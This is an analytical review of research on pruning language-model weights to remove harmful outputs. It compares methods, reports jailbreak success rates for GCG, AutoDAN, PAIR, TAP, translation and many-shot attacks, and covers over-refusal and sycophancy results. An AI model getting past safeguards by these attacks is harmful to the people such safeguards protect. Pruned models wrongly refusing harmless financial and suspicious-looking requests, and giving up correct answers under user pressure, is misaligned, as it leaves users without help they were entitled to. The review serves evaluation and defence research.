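To test whether B-TAP makes any ability look separable, Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove factual knowledge. They scored the weights on answers to 1,000 trivia questions, pruned at many strengths and plotted the same two measures. Harmfulness fell roughly linearly with trivia accuracy in all three of their main models. So the method does not automatically produce the sharp bend seen in the curves for harmful answers.

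The comparison with factual knowledge is a little unfair, because harmful answers also need facts. A model that loses its knowledge of chemistry will also write worse instructions for making a poison. Trivia questions also cover every subject, while the harmful requests cover only a few. A narrow, harmless behaviour, such as writing recipes, would be a better comparison. If B-TAP could remove recipe writing without affecting trivia, there would be less reason to think that harmful answers are unusually easy to separate from other abilities.

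The trivia experiment also shows that comparing the highest-scoring weights for two abilities can miss a dependence between them. The weights that B-TAP selects for harmful answers and for trivia hardly overlap, yet deleting the trivia weights made harmful answers worse.

How well an ability can be separated from others can also vary between models. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the ability to tell whether a request is harmful. They succeeded in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with little loss of trivia accuracy, although the model's average on a group of reasoning and language benchmarks fell from 0.66 to 0.51. They found no setting that worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because trivia accuracy and coherence declined along with the ability to detect harm.

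### From malware to hate speech

Different kinds of harmful answers might rely on separate weights, or they might share them. To find out, Orgad and colleagues scored weights on answers from one category of harm and tested the pruned model on another, again with refusals disabled. Some requests belong to two categories (a program that steals personal data is both malware and a privacy violation), so the researchers removed them from both the scoring set and the test set, with manual checks.

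Pruning the weights identified from malware answers substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Almost every other pair of categories showed similar transfer. The weights selected for different categories also overlapped with each other, but hardly overlapped with the weights for trivia.

A developer may therefore not need examples of every kind of harm, but it also becomes hard to remove one kind and keep another. A company that wanted its model to write adult fiction but not malware would probably lose some of both.

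It is less clear what the categories have in common. The shared weights might support compliance with requests that the model has learned to refuse, or they might partly support the step-by-step format that many harmful answers use. Adding many harmless step-by-step guides to the preservation set would help distinguish these explanations. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, described the weights as general across harm types. The current version claims only that the types share some components, which is more consistent with a partial overlap.

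### The same method applied to sycophancy

Whether a behaviour looks separable can depend on how utility is measured. Shapira and colleagues used B-TAP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reduce sycophancy. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it gave up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. They set 1,000 weights to zero, compared with at least 40,000 in the experiments on harmful answers.

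| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user (familiar wording) | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Gives in when the user objects to its answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| Trivia accuracy | 62.4% | 61.6% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 57.0% | 57.7% | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| Shift towards a correct answer from a reliable source (log-odds) | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

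Every measure of sycophancy fell by a third or more, including the one that used a form of pressure absent from the pruning examples. Deleting random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

The last row shows how much pruning weakened useful corrections. In these tests, the model first answered a question wrongly, and then a source described as reliable, such as a professor or a textbook, gave the right answer. In Llama, pruning cut the resulting shift towards the right answer by 53%, from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds. This means the correction multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 17 after pruning, compared with about 460 before. Pruning cut Llama's shift towards a user's false claim by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where pruning cut the useful shift by 25% and the harmful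 one by 42%.

Shapira and colleagues then selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of these were also in the sycophancy set. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples reproduced 70–85% of that set, and a selection based on trivia matched only about 1% of it.

Sycophancy looks separable from useful abilities when the measure is trivia accuracy, but entangled with them when the measure is a model's willingness to accept a good correction. The curves for harmful answers measure utility only by trivia accuracy, so pruning for harmful answers could have a similar side effect that the curves don't show. Pruning to reduce sycophancy about facts had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or uncritical support for a user's personal views, whereas pruning for one category of harm affected most of the others.

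### Evidence that safety is entangled

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They looked for directions in a model that affect only safety. A direction is a pattern of change across many numbers, such as raising one weight by two units for every unit another falls, and a subspace contains all the combinations of a few directions. The subspaces that strongly affected behaviour amplified usefulness and harmfulness together. Harmful and useful prompts also activated overlapping regions of the model's internal state. The researchers conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning, which complicates any defence that relies on a separate safety subspace.

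The two findings can both be true because the methods search for different things. A harmful answer might need weights A, B and C, for example, while an ordinary answer needs only A and B. A search for directions with a strong effect would mostly find A and B, and changing them would affect both kinds of answer. B-TAP would protect A and B and delete C. This fits the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the protected list seems to have ruled out most of the candidates for deletion.

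The example doesn't completely remove the tension, because the weights that B-TAP deletes also define a subspace. Its results would contradict a claim that no subspace affects harm much more than utility, but Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence concerns only subspaces that strongly affect behaviour and those linked to safety training. Applying both methods to the OLMo checkpoints would allow a more direct comparison. If Orgad and colleagues are right about compression, the overlap between harmful and useful directions might also shrink between SFT and DPO.

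## Weighing the safety gained against the utility lost

Pruned models refuse more often, including some harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues use trivia accuracy to plot utility, but it barely reflects these mistaken refusals because models rarely refuse trivia questions. Si and colleagues measure over-refusal separately and find that pruning doubles it on their main model.

### The comparison on Mistral-7B

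Si and colleagues compared beam pruning with three other methods on Mistral-7B. They gave each version of the model harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless but suspicious-looking requests from JailbreakBench, and ordinary questions from MT-Bench, and sampled three answers to each prompt.

The three alternatives are DPO, Circuit Breakers and goal prioritization. Circuit Breakers fine-tunes the model to produce random text when a prompt is unsafe. Goal prioritization leaves the parameters unchanged and prefixes every request with a 775-token instruction to rank safety above helpfulness, including two worked examples. The last column is calculated from the others.

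| Method | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Utility (out of 10) | Extra wrongful refusals per unsafe answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 | – |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 | 0.2 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 100% | 8.16 | 3.4 |
| Goal prioritization | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 | 1.6 |
| Beam pruning | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 | 1.1 |

Given 1,000 harmful requests, the original model would answer about 228 unsafely and the pruned model about 12, a reduction of 216. Given 1,000 harmless requests that look suspicious, the original would wrongly refuse about 227 and the pruned model about 460, an increase of 233. For equal numbers of each kind of request, pruning therefore adds about one wrongful refusal for every unsafe answer it avoids.

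The one-for-one rate holds only if the two kinds of request are equally common, which would be true of few services. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 2,000 harmless ones that look suspicious. Pruning would then avoid about 22 unsafe answers and add about 466 wrongful refusals, or 21 for each unsafe answer avoided. Those refusals may be justified if the 22 answers would have given working instructions for a nerve agent, but not if they would have been merely rude.

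Si and colleagues describe the loss of utility as minimal. Average utility fell from 8.07 to 7.13 on a scale that starts at 1, which could mean that every answer got a little worse or that about 13% of answers became worthless. They don't report scores for each question, so readers can't tell which happened. Goal prioritization scored slightly higher on utility (7.33) and gave no unsafe answers, but its refusal rate on harmless requests was 14 percentage points higher.

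The Circuit Breakers result shows that a utility score can be a poor measure of over-refusal. That model had the highest utility score in the table, above even the original model's, but failed every harmless request that looked suspicious. The MT-Bench questions were apparently not close enough to sensitive topics to trigger the problem.

### A light version of DPO

DPO looks weak in this comparison because it removed only about a quarter of the unsafe answers, but it also did little damage. Over-refusal rose by one percentage point, which is about three answers if Si and colleagues used 100 harmless prompts, and utility fell by 0.12. One would expect small changes in every measure if the training hardly changed the model.

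The settings suggest the same. Si and colleagues trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on a public set of safety preferences, using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which limits how complex the change can be, and $\alpha$ scales the size of the change. Si and colleagues set $r$ to 32 and $\alpha$ to 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that means training about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original 16.8 million.

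The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, probably explains the weak result better than low rank alone, since a small number of well-aimed changes can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. Si and colleagues used 0.000005. Orgad and colleagues used a rate 100 times as high when they fine-tuned Llama with LoRA for one epoch on harmless instructions, and that was enough to weaken the model's refusals. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a few DPO runs at higher rates would have shown whether this rate was too low.

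A fuller DPO stage can reduce harmful outputs further. Orgad and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B before any pruning, supplying the opening of a harmful answer each time. The harmfulness score was 0.59 after SFT and 0.28 after DPO, but rose again to 0.45 after reinforcement learning. These scores come from a different test and aren't directly comparable with Si and colleagues' rates, but they suggest that a drop from 22.8% to 17.0% is not the limit of preference training.

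The comparison was uneven in other ways too. Beam pruning used examples from Mistral-7B itself and allowed a choice among several pruned models, whereas Si and colleagues describe only one DPO configuration, trained on examples from elsewhere. They also ran DPO on only one model and included no SFT or RLHF baseline, although those are the methods they criticise.

A fairer test would train DPO on pairs made from the model's own unsafe answers and suitable refusals, try several learning rates, and select the best run by the same rule used for pruning. It would then compare the two methods at the same rate of over-refusal. If a DPO model that also refused 46% of the harmless requests still gave unsafe answers 10% of the time, pruning would have a real advantage. The table shows only that beam pruning reduced unsafe answers more than a single light DPO run did, and it doesn't include a full preference-training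 pipeline.

The Circuit Breakers baseline is hard to interpret for the two larger Mistral models. Si and colleagues used a published checkpoint for Mistral-7B, but they don't explain how they built the larger versions. On those models, the unsafe rate stayed about the same or rose slightly (24.2% to 24.3%, and 15.8% to 17.2%), which a failed training run could explain as easily as a failed method.

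### Larger, compressed and multimodal models

Beam pruning reduced the unsafe rate in every model that Si and colleagues tried. The costs varied much more:

| Model | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Utility | Extra wrongful refusals per unsafe answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 | 0.7 |
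| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 | 0.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-SimPO (8B) | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 | fewer refusals |

Pruning increased wrongful refusals less in the two larger Mistral models than in Mistral-7B, but it also removed a smaller share of their unsafe answers. After pruning, the 23-billion-parameter Mistral-Small scored 8.06 for utility, level with the 8.07 of the unpruned Mistral-7B. On this measure, pruning erased the larger model's lead over a model a third of its size, a loss that is hard to call negligible.

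The result for the 8-bit model is useful to anyone who runs compressed models on cheap hardware, because pruning worked there without new settings. The comparison with goal prioritization is unclear, because Si and colleagues report two over-refusal rates for that method on the compressed model, 60.3% in their table and 48.3% in their text. The pruned model refuses fewer harmless requests, by 19 percentage points using the first figure but only 7 using the second.

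For LLaVA, Si and colleagues measured the unsafe rate with requests that combine text and images, and utility with questions about pictures. Pruning did better than a one-sentence safety prompt on both measures, and also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. With the safety prompt, 2.49% of LLaVA's answers were unsafe and it refused 66.3% of harmless requests. But the harmless requests were the same text prompts as before, so nobody yet knows whether the pruned LLaVA refuses harmless requests that include images, such as a request to describe a photograph of a kitchen knife.

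Gemma had the worst trade-off between safety and utility. It gave few unsafe answers before pruning, so pruning prevented only about 47 per 1,000 harmful requests, while adding 225 wrongful refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. After pruning, it refused almost two thirds of the harmless requests. A developer with a model like this would have good reason not to prune it.

Llama-3-SimPO, by contrast, gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer wrongful refusals after pruning. It is a version of Llama 3 trained further with SimPO, another preference-training method, and Si and colleagues say this training broke its safety alignment. It is odd that such a model refused 43% of harmless requests before pruning. One possibility is that pruning removed weights behind both harmful answers and misplaced refusals, which the ratio doesn't distinguish. Another is that pruning damaged the model more generally, since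 it lost more utility than any other model in the table (1.48 points). Si and colleagues offer no explanation, but reading fifty of the model's answers to harmless requests from before and after pruning might show which is right.

Another reason for caution about the last three rows is that the over-refusal test probably differed between models. The over-refusal rates for the Mistral models and LLaVA all fit a test with 300 answers, such as 100 prompts answered three times each, but the starting rates of 40.2% for Qwen1.5 and 42.5% for Gemma can't be shares of 300.

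### Refusals close to forbidden topics

B-TAP deletes far fewer weights than beam pruning, and general scores fell only slightly in Orgad and colleagues' models. In the table below, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The reasoning score averages six benchmarks.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
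| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Perplexity | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Orgad and colleagues then tested the pruned models on harmless questions about money. They chose this subject because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those for insider trading strategies, so legitimate financial advice is closely related to what the pruning targets. They picked examples by hand from a collection of harmful requests and used them to generate harmless questions.

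| Model | Refuses, before → after | Apologises, before → after | Gives a long answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 0% | 86.4% → 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0% → 1.4% | 0% → 73.0% | 98.7% → 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 45.9% | 98.8% → 89.7% |

Llama lost most of its usefulness on financial questions. After pruning, it would refuse about 678 more out of every 1,000 harmless ones than before, while its trivia accuracy fell by four points. The Qwen models mostly apologised and then answered anyway, which is irritating but reduces their usefulness much less. Answers also became slightly less coherent.

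Orgad and colleagues say that mechanistic compression predicts this, since deleting weights tied to forbidden topics should also disrupt harmless answers on related topics. They also infer from the increased caution that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusals.

The choice of examples may have contributed, because without safety-related prompts the preservation set probably contained few questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Weights that matter mainly for answering a legitimate question about tax shelters, for example, would then get no protection. Adding harmless questions of this kind, with helpful answers, to the set would be easy to test, but it might make pruning less effective if harmful answers depend on the same weights.

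Beam pruning could run into the same problem through its classifier. The model card for the classifier Si and colleagues use, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice" among its hazards, so ordinary advice about a pension could count as unsafe. If such answers enter the harmful set, the search will target weights that help the model give advice, and the unsafe rate will fall when the model stops giving it. Si and colleagues allow for changing the classifier's categories, and a developer who wants a model for a clinic or a law firm should do so before collecting any examples.

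### False alarms about harm

A pruned model might still be useful as a moderator that flags harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues see promise in this because their pruned models can mostly still recognise harm, despite having trouble producing harmful content. To test this, the researchers gave each model harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and asked whether each request was harmful.

Llama still recognised nearly all the harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it called harmful rose from 2% to 32%. Qwen2.5-14B recognised 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%, and called 8% of harmless ones harmful, up from none.

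A model with a 32% false-alarm rate would be a poor moderator. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the original Llama would report those 10 and about 20 harmless ones, while the pruned version would report the same 10 and about 317 harmless ones. Everyday messages would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless requests in the test were written as counterparts to harmful ones. For their main comparison, Orgad and colleagues combine accuracy on harmful and harmless requests into one score, which makes the change look milder because near-perfect detection of harmful requests offsets the false alarms.

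These results also depend on the researchers supplying a neutral opening for the answer, which a normal user wouldn't do. Without it, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B refused to classify 91% of the requests, compared with none before pruning, and the pruned Llama refused 18%. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, both pruned models refused almost every time. Given the first few words of an explanation, they did fairly well, with Llama scoring 4.2 out of 5 and Qwen 3.9, down from 4.6 and 5.0. So the models keep the ability, but a company that wanted to use it would have to build the opening into its software.

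### How the unsafe rate can flatter a cautious model

Si and colleagues' safety results depend on Llama Guard 4, which caught only 69% of unsafe answers (its recall) in Meta's test. NVIDIA's copy of the model card confirms that this figure is for answers rather than prompts. This recall and the reported F1 score of 61%, which combines recall with precision, imply a precision of about 55%, so nearly half of the answers Llama Guard 4 flagged in that test were safe.

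Low recall alone would not make pruning look more effective than it is. If the classifier missed 31% of unsafe answers from both models and raised no false alarms, the true counts on HarmBench would be about 199 before pruning and 10 after, instead of 137 and 7, which is a 95% reduction in either case. The comparison would overstate pruning's benefit only if the classifier missed a larger share of the pruned model's unsafe answers than of the original model's.

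The classifier's published error rates can't be used to correct the results. At the false-positive rate from Meta's test, even a perfectly safe model would have an unsafe rate of about 11%, but the pruned Mistral-7B's rate was 1.17%. Its answers must be easier to classify than those in Meta's test, or the refusal rule must discard most of the false positives.

That rule has a sensible motive. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, human reviewers checked 500 labels from a judge model and found 43 safe answers that the judge had called unsafe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. Using a list of refusal phrases to identify safe answers would prevent errors like these, but it would also count harmful answers that begin with an apology as safe.

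Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers, 5 of which contain a listed phrase. If the classifier catches 69% of the rest, it labels 66 as unsafe. If pruning then adds a listed phrase, such as an apology or a warning, to 45 more answers and changes nothing else, the count drops to 35, although the answers are just as harmful as before.

After B-TAP, Qwen2.5-14B apologised in 73% of its answers to harmless financial questions but generally answered them anyway. A model that did the same with harmful requests would look much safer than it was. The list of refusal phrases is also broad, with entries such as "As an" and "I do not" that appear in many kinds of sentences.

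Refusal phrases probably account for much of the measured improvement in Mistral-7B. Si and colleagues report that refusals on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2% of answers after pruning. If they used the same list of phrases to count these refusals, at most 6.8% of the pruned model's answers could have counted as unsafe, however the classifier labelled them. Before pruning, 44.3% of answers contained no refusal phrase, and the classifier flagged about half of those (22.8% of all answers). Had that share stayed the same, the increase in refusals alone would have lowered the unsafe rate from 22.8% to 3.5%, which is about nine tenths of the total fall.

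Most of those refusals are probably genuine. The pruned model also assigns a lower probability to the openings of unsafe answers, and it gave 9 unsafe answers on a second collection of harmful questions, down from 188. But Si and colleagues used the same phrase-list rule in their main test and don't report a count without it. Rescoring the saved answers without the phrase list would take an afternoon.

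The researchers checked their classifier against GPT-5 mini and considered the 84% agreement between the two judges high. However, two judges that each flagged 23% of answers at random would agree 65% of the time. If the classifier and GPT-5 mini also disagreed on 16% of answers in a 600-answer test, they would disagree on 96 answers, far more than the 7 unsafe answers in the headline result. The agreement rate also doesn't show which model would gain from switching judges.

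*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) provides a better example of such a check. Its three extra judges agreed with the main one on 85–91% of answers to harmful requests, which is at most modestly better. But the researchers also recalculated their main result with every judge. Their model complied with 1.96% to 2.82% of harmful requests, depending on the judge, so the disagreements hardly affect the conclusion.

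The choice of judge matters most when unsafe answers are rare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges with human labels on the same 1,040 answers, of which humans considered 48 (4.6%) harmful. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool was close to the human rate, at about 5.6%, but it missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers and flagged 45 that humans did not consider harmful. A judge can therefore produce a plausible overall rate while flagging mostly the wrong answers.

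*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audited judge models using 6,442 samples checked by humans, warns that a model can look robust because its style of answering leads judges to miss harmful content. Judging errors can also make a pruned model look less safe than it is. In a jailbreak test, Orgad and colleagues found that a search for refusal phrases counted a pruned model's gibberish as successful attacks, since gibberish contains no refusals. An older version of Llama Guard couldn't distinguish new harmful content from text the model had repeated from the prompt.

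Phrase lists may exaggerate over-refusal for the same reason that they understate harm. A search for "I'm sorry" would wrongly count most of Qwen's apologetic financial answers as refusals. Si and colleagues don't say how they identify wrongful refusals. Their judge model gave Mistral-7B's answers to the harmless requests an average of 7.71 before pruning and 7.73 after, even though the refusal rate had doubled. Either many of the replies counted as refusals were still helpful, or the judge scores refusals highly. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because the judge gave 9.95 out of 10 to the replies to harmful requests under goal prioritization, none of which counted as unsafe.

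### A minimum set of tests

Anyone judging a pruned model needs results for the original and the pruned version on the same prompts, with the same settings and the same judges. Six tests would catch the problems described above:

1. Send both models harmful requests and sort the answers into refusals, usable harmful answers, harmless answers and gibberish. Use at least two judges, report the result for each, and don't let a refusal phrase decide the label. People should read the answers on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of those that contain an apology.
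2. Run benchmarks in several areas, including instruction following, code and open-ended writing. Report each score separately, along with the share of answers that became useless.
3. Send harmless requests that look suspicious, and record whether the user got what they asked for. An apology followed by a full answer belongs in its own category.
4. For every type of harm in the pruning examples, write harmless questions on the same subject. If the examples include fraud, ask about mortgages and tax. If they include malware, ask how to secure a home router.
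5. Take a random sample of requests from the people who will use the model and count the refusals. This gives the base rate for working out the real trade between unsafe answers and wrongful refusals.
6. If the model will moderate content, measure its false alarms and refusals without supplying the start of its answer.

The number of different prompts limits how small a change these tests can detect. For a refusal rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

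$$\pm 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A rate of 30% measured on 100 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, which falls to about 3 with 1,000 prompts. Sampling each prompt three times helps less than tripling the number of prompts, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. Measuring rare failures also takes large samples. If a model refuses none of 300 ordinary requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 refusals a day on a service that receives a million such requests.

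## Testing whether the harm can return

After pruning a model, a developer could make four claims about it, each stronger than the one before:

1. The chosen parameters are zero.
2. The model gives fewer harmful answers in the tests.
3. The model cannot give harmful answers.
4. The model no longer holds the knowledge behind those answers.

Only the claim that the pruned parameters are zero is certain, because anyone with the model's file can check them, and it stays true only until someone changes the file. The claim that the model gives fewer harmful answers in the tests is statistical and applies to requests like those tested. The claim that the model cannot give harmful answers covers every possible prompt, so one usable harmful answer refutes it and no number of failed attempts can prove it. Machine unlearning tries to erase knowledge, so that a model behaves as if it had never seen certain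 training data. Orgad and colleagues say they target the ability to write harmful answers rather than the knowledge behind it.

### What seven unsafe answers can show

Si and colleagues report a lowest unsafe rate of 1.17% for Mistral-7B, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33–2.33%. Their percentages fit a test of 200 prompts with three answers each, which would mean 7 unsafe answers out of 600, with an interval of 2 to 14. At 1.17%, a million similar requests would produce about 11,700 unsafe answers, with an interval of about 3,300 to 23,300.

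The estimate would not apply to a different mix of requests, because all seven unsafe answers contained misinformation or disinformation. If 100 of the 600 answers were to requests for such content, the unsafe rate for those requests would be 7%. A service where they made up half of all harmful requests could then expect about 35,000 unsafe answers per million harmful requests.

Si and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the harm in the other categories as completely eliminated. If a category had 100 answers and none was unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or higher because three answers to the same prompt are not independent. Their own results on a second collection of harmful questions also weaken the claim, since the nine unsafe answers there came from six categories, including malware, fraud and privacy violations.

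"Similar requests" is also a narrow condition, because the test prompts were worded somewhat like the prompts used for pruning, and users may word theirs quite differently. Si and colleagues compared the two sets using a score from 0 to 1 for shared sequences of words. They found no duplicates, but the harmful test prompts averaged 0.45, against 0.35 for another set of prompts they used as a reference.

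The unsafe rate counts answers, but a determined user can ask again. If every harmful request had the same 1.17% chance of success, then 100 attempts at one request would produce at least one unsafe answer 69% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0117)^{100} \approx 0.69$$

The chance of an unsafe answer probably varies by prompt. With three answers per prompt, the seven unsafe answers came from between three and seven prompts. If a few prompts nearly always produce unsafe answers and the rest never do, asking again will rarely change the result. Sampling 50 answers to each of 20 prompts would help show whether this is the case.

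### Removed or only refused

A model can give fewer harmful answers because it has lost part of the ability to write them or because it refuses more often. If pruning left the ability in place, any method that gets around refusals will bring the harmful answers back.

Most of the improvement that Si and colleagues measured on Mistral-7B came from refusals, which rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and they didn't test the model with refusals disabled. They do have one piece of evidence that pruning did more than increase refusals. Given the text of an unsafe answer, the pruned model assigned much lower probabilities than before to the first token and to some later tokens, such as the name of an explosive. A change limited to refusals would mostly affect the opening. But they give no figure for how common these later changes are, so the evidence for lost ability is thin.

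Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models with refusal disabled, and their ability to write harmful answers remained impaired. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Llama answered a request about identity theft with little more than "not safe, legal, and healthy topic".

Those results support the claim that harm is rarer even without refusals, but they refute the claim that the models cannot produce it. The pruned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still scored 0.46 in this test, the same score as a model that gave fully usable answers to almost half of the requests and nothing useful to the rest. Results also depend on the starting model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, most of the benefit disappeared without refusals. Si and colleagues pruned an earlier version of that model, and B-TAP is a different method, so beam pruning might do better or worse in a test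 with refusals disabled.

### Explaining harm and producing it

Pruned models can still recognise harmful requests and explain what is wrong with them, provided someone supplies the opening words so that they don't refuse. To test whether explaining and producing harm depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues also deleted the weights that support refusing, explaining or recognising harm, then measured the effect on the other abilities.

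Deleting refusal weights had the opposite effect to pruning, and showed that a model can write harmful text without being able to explain why it is harmful. After the more aggressive of two such deletions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote harmful answers with a score of 0.64, but it recognised only 18% of harmful requests as harmful. The quality of its explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4 out of 5. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it wrote that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean games about pirates.

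Any two of the four abilities share less than 4% of their combined weights, but the abilities may not be independent. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights for explaining harm from the same Qwen model, its harmfulness score after a supplied opening rose from 0.17 to 0.51. They suggest that some of these weights also contribute to refusing.

A model can explain a danger without knowing how to cause it. To explain why a nerve agent is dangerous, for example, it only needs to know that nerve agents kill people. Good explanations from a pruned model therefore show only that it still has knowledge about harm. Retraining the model on a small number of new examples is a better test of whether the technical knowledge remains, because so few examples cannot supply much of it.

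### Attacks through the prompt

Si and colleagues tested four automated attacks that try to get around a model's safeguards through the prompt alone. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that makes the model comply, while PAIR and TAP use a language model to write and improve prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to an unsafe answer before and after pruning.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-SimPO (8B) |
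|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 → 1.17 | 8.00 → 0.67 | 5.67 → 1.00 | 20.2 → 3.67 |
| GCG | 53.2 → 17.5 | 51.0 → 25.0 | 25.8 → 9.50 | 58.2 → 23.3 |
| AutoDAN | 45.7 → 0.67 | 39.2 → 14.7 | 11.8 → 2.33 | 65.5 → 10.2 |
| PAIR | 54.0 → 21.8 | 26.0 → 7.50 | 16.5 → 9.00 | 68.2 → 43.0 |
| TAP | 51.2 → 13.5 | 29.5 → 6.67 | 9.00 → 3.17 | 45.0 → 29.8 |

Pruning lowered the success rate of every attack on every model. But on the pruned Mistral-7B, every attack except AutoDAN still succeeded far more often than the headline rate of 1.17%, and PAIR succeeded about 19 times as often as direct requests. On the pruned Llama-3-SimPO, PAIR succeeded 43% of the time, more than twice the rate for direct requests to the original model.

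On Mistral-7B, goal prioritization, which puts a long safety instruction in front of every request, resisted three of the four attacks better than pruning did. With the instruction, GCG succeeded 0% of the time, PAIR 8.33% and TAP 4.33%. Pruning did better against AutoDAN, which succeeded 0.67% of the time, compared with 2.00% under goal prioritization. The instruction also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so pruning may still be the better choice for some uses, though not for its resistance to attack.

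Real attackers could do better than these figures suggest. Si and colleagues used Mistral-7B to write the prompts for PAIR and TAP, and a stronger model might write better ones. They also describe the original Mistral-7B as the target of the attacks. If they developed the prompts against the original and then reused them on the pruned version, they tested only whether old attacks still work. Attacks developed against the pruned model would be a harder test.

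Orgad and colleagues tested other classes of attack, leaving refusals in place. These are average harmfulness scores before and after B-TAP:

| Class of attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into other languages | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.064 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.017 |
| Translation plus a known jailbreak instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
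| Encoded text | model can't read it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Text found by automated search (GCG) | 0.281 → 0.002 | attack failed before pruning | attack failed before pruning |
| Long prompt with 256 examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 99% for translated prompts with a jailbreak instruction. Compared with translation alone, adding the instruction made the original models more harmful but the pruned models less harmful. This is likely because the pruned models are more cautious and a familiar jailbreak instruction makes a harmful request easier to spot. If so, much of the 99% reduction comes from refusals and is weak evidence of what the models are able to write.

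Long prompts that contain many examples of a model complying were the clearest failure. In Llama, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 44% with 256 examples, and with fewer examples the benefit disappeared altogether:

| Examples in the prompt | Original Llama | Pruned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.276 |
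| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 |

With 16 examples, the pruned model scored slightly worse than the original, and with 32 it scored slightly better. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so pruning gave no measurable protection in either case, although Orgad and colleagues' summary says it reduced harmfulness across all these attacks. The scores take the worst of three attempts at each request, so they are higher for both models than scores from single attempts would be.

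The examples in the prompt may replace some of what the deleted weights contributed. Shapira and colleagues found that models pruned for sycophancy could still learn new patterns from examples in a prompt, and a model pruned for harm may be able to do the same. That doesn't explain why both Qwen models resisted, scoring about 0.02 or less with 256 examples. The pruned Llama looked almost perfect with no examples in the prompt, so a developer who tests a pruned model only with short prompts could miss this failure.

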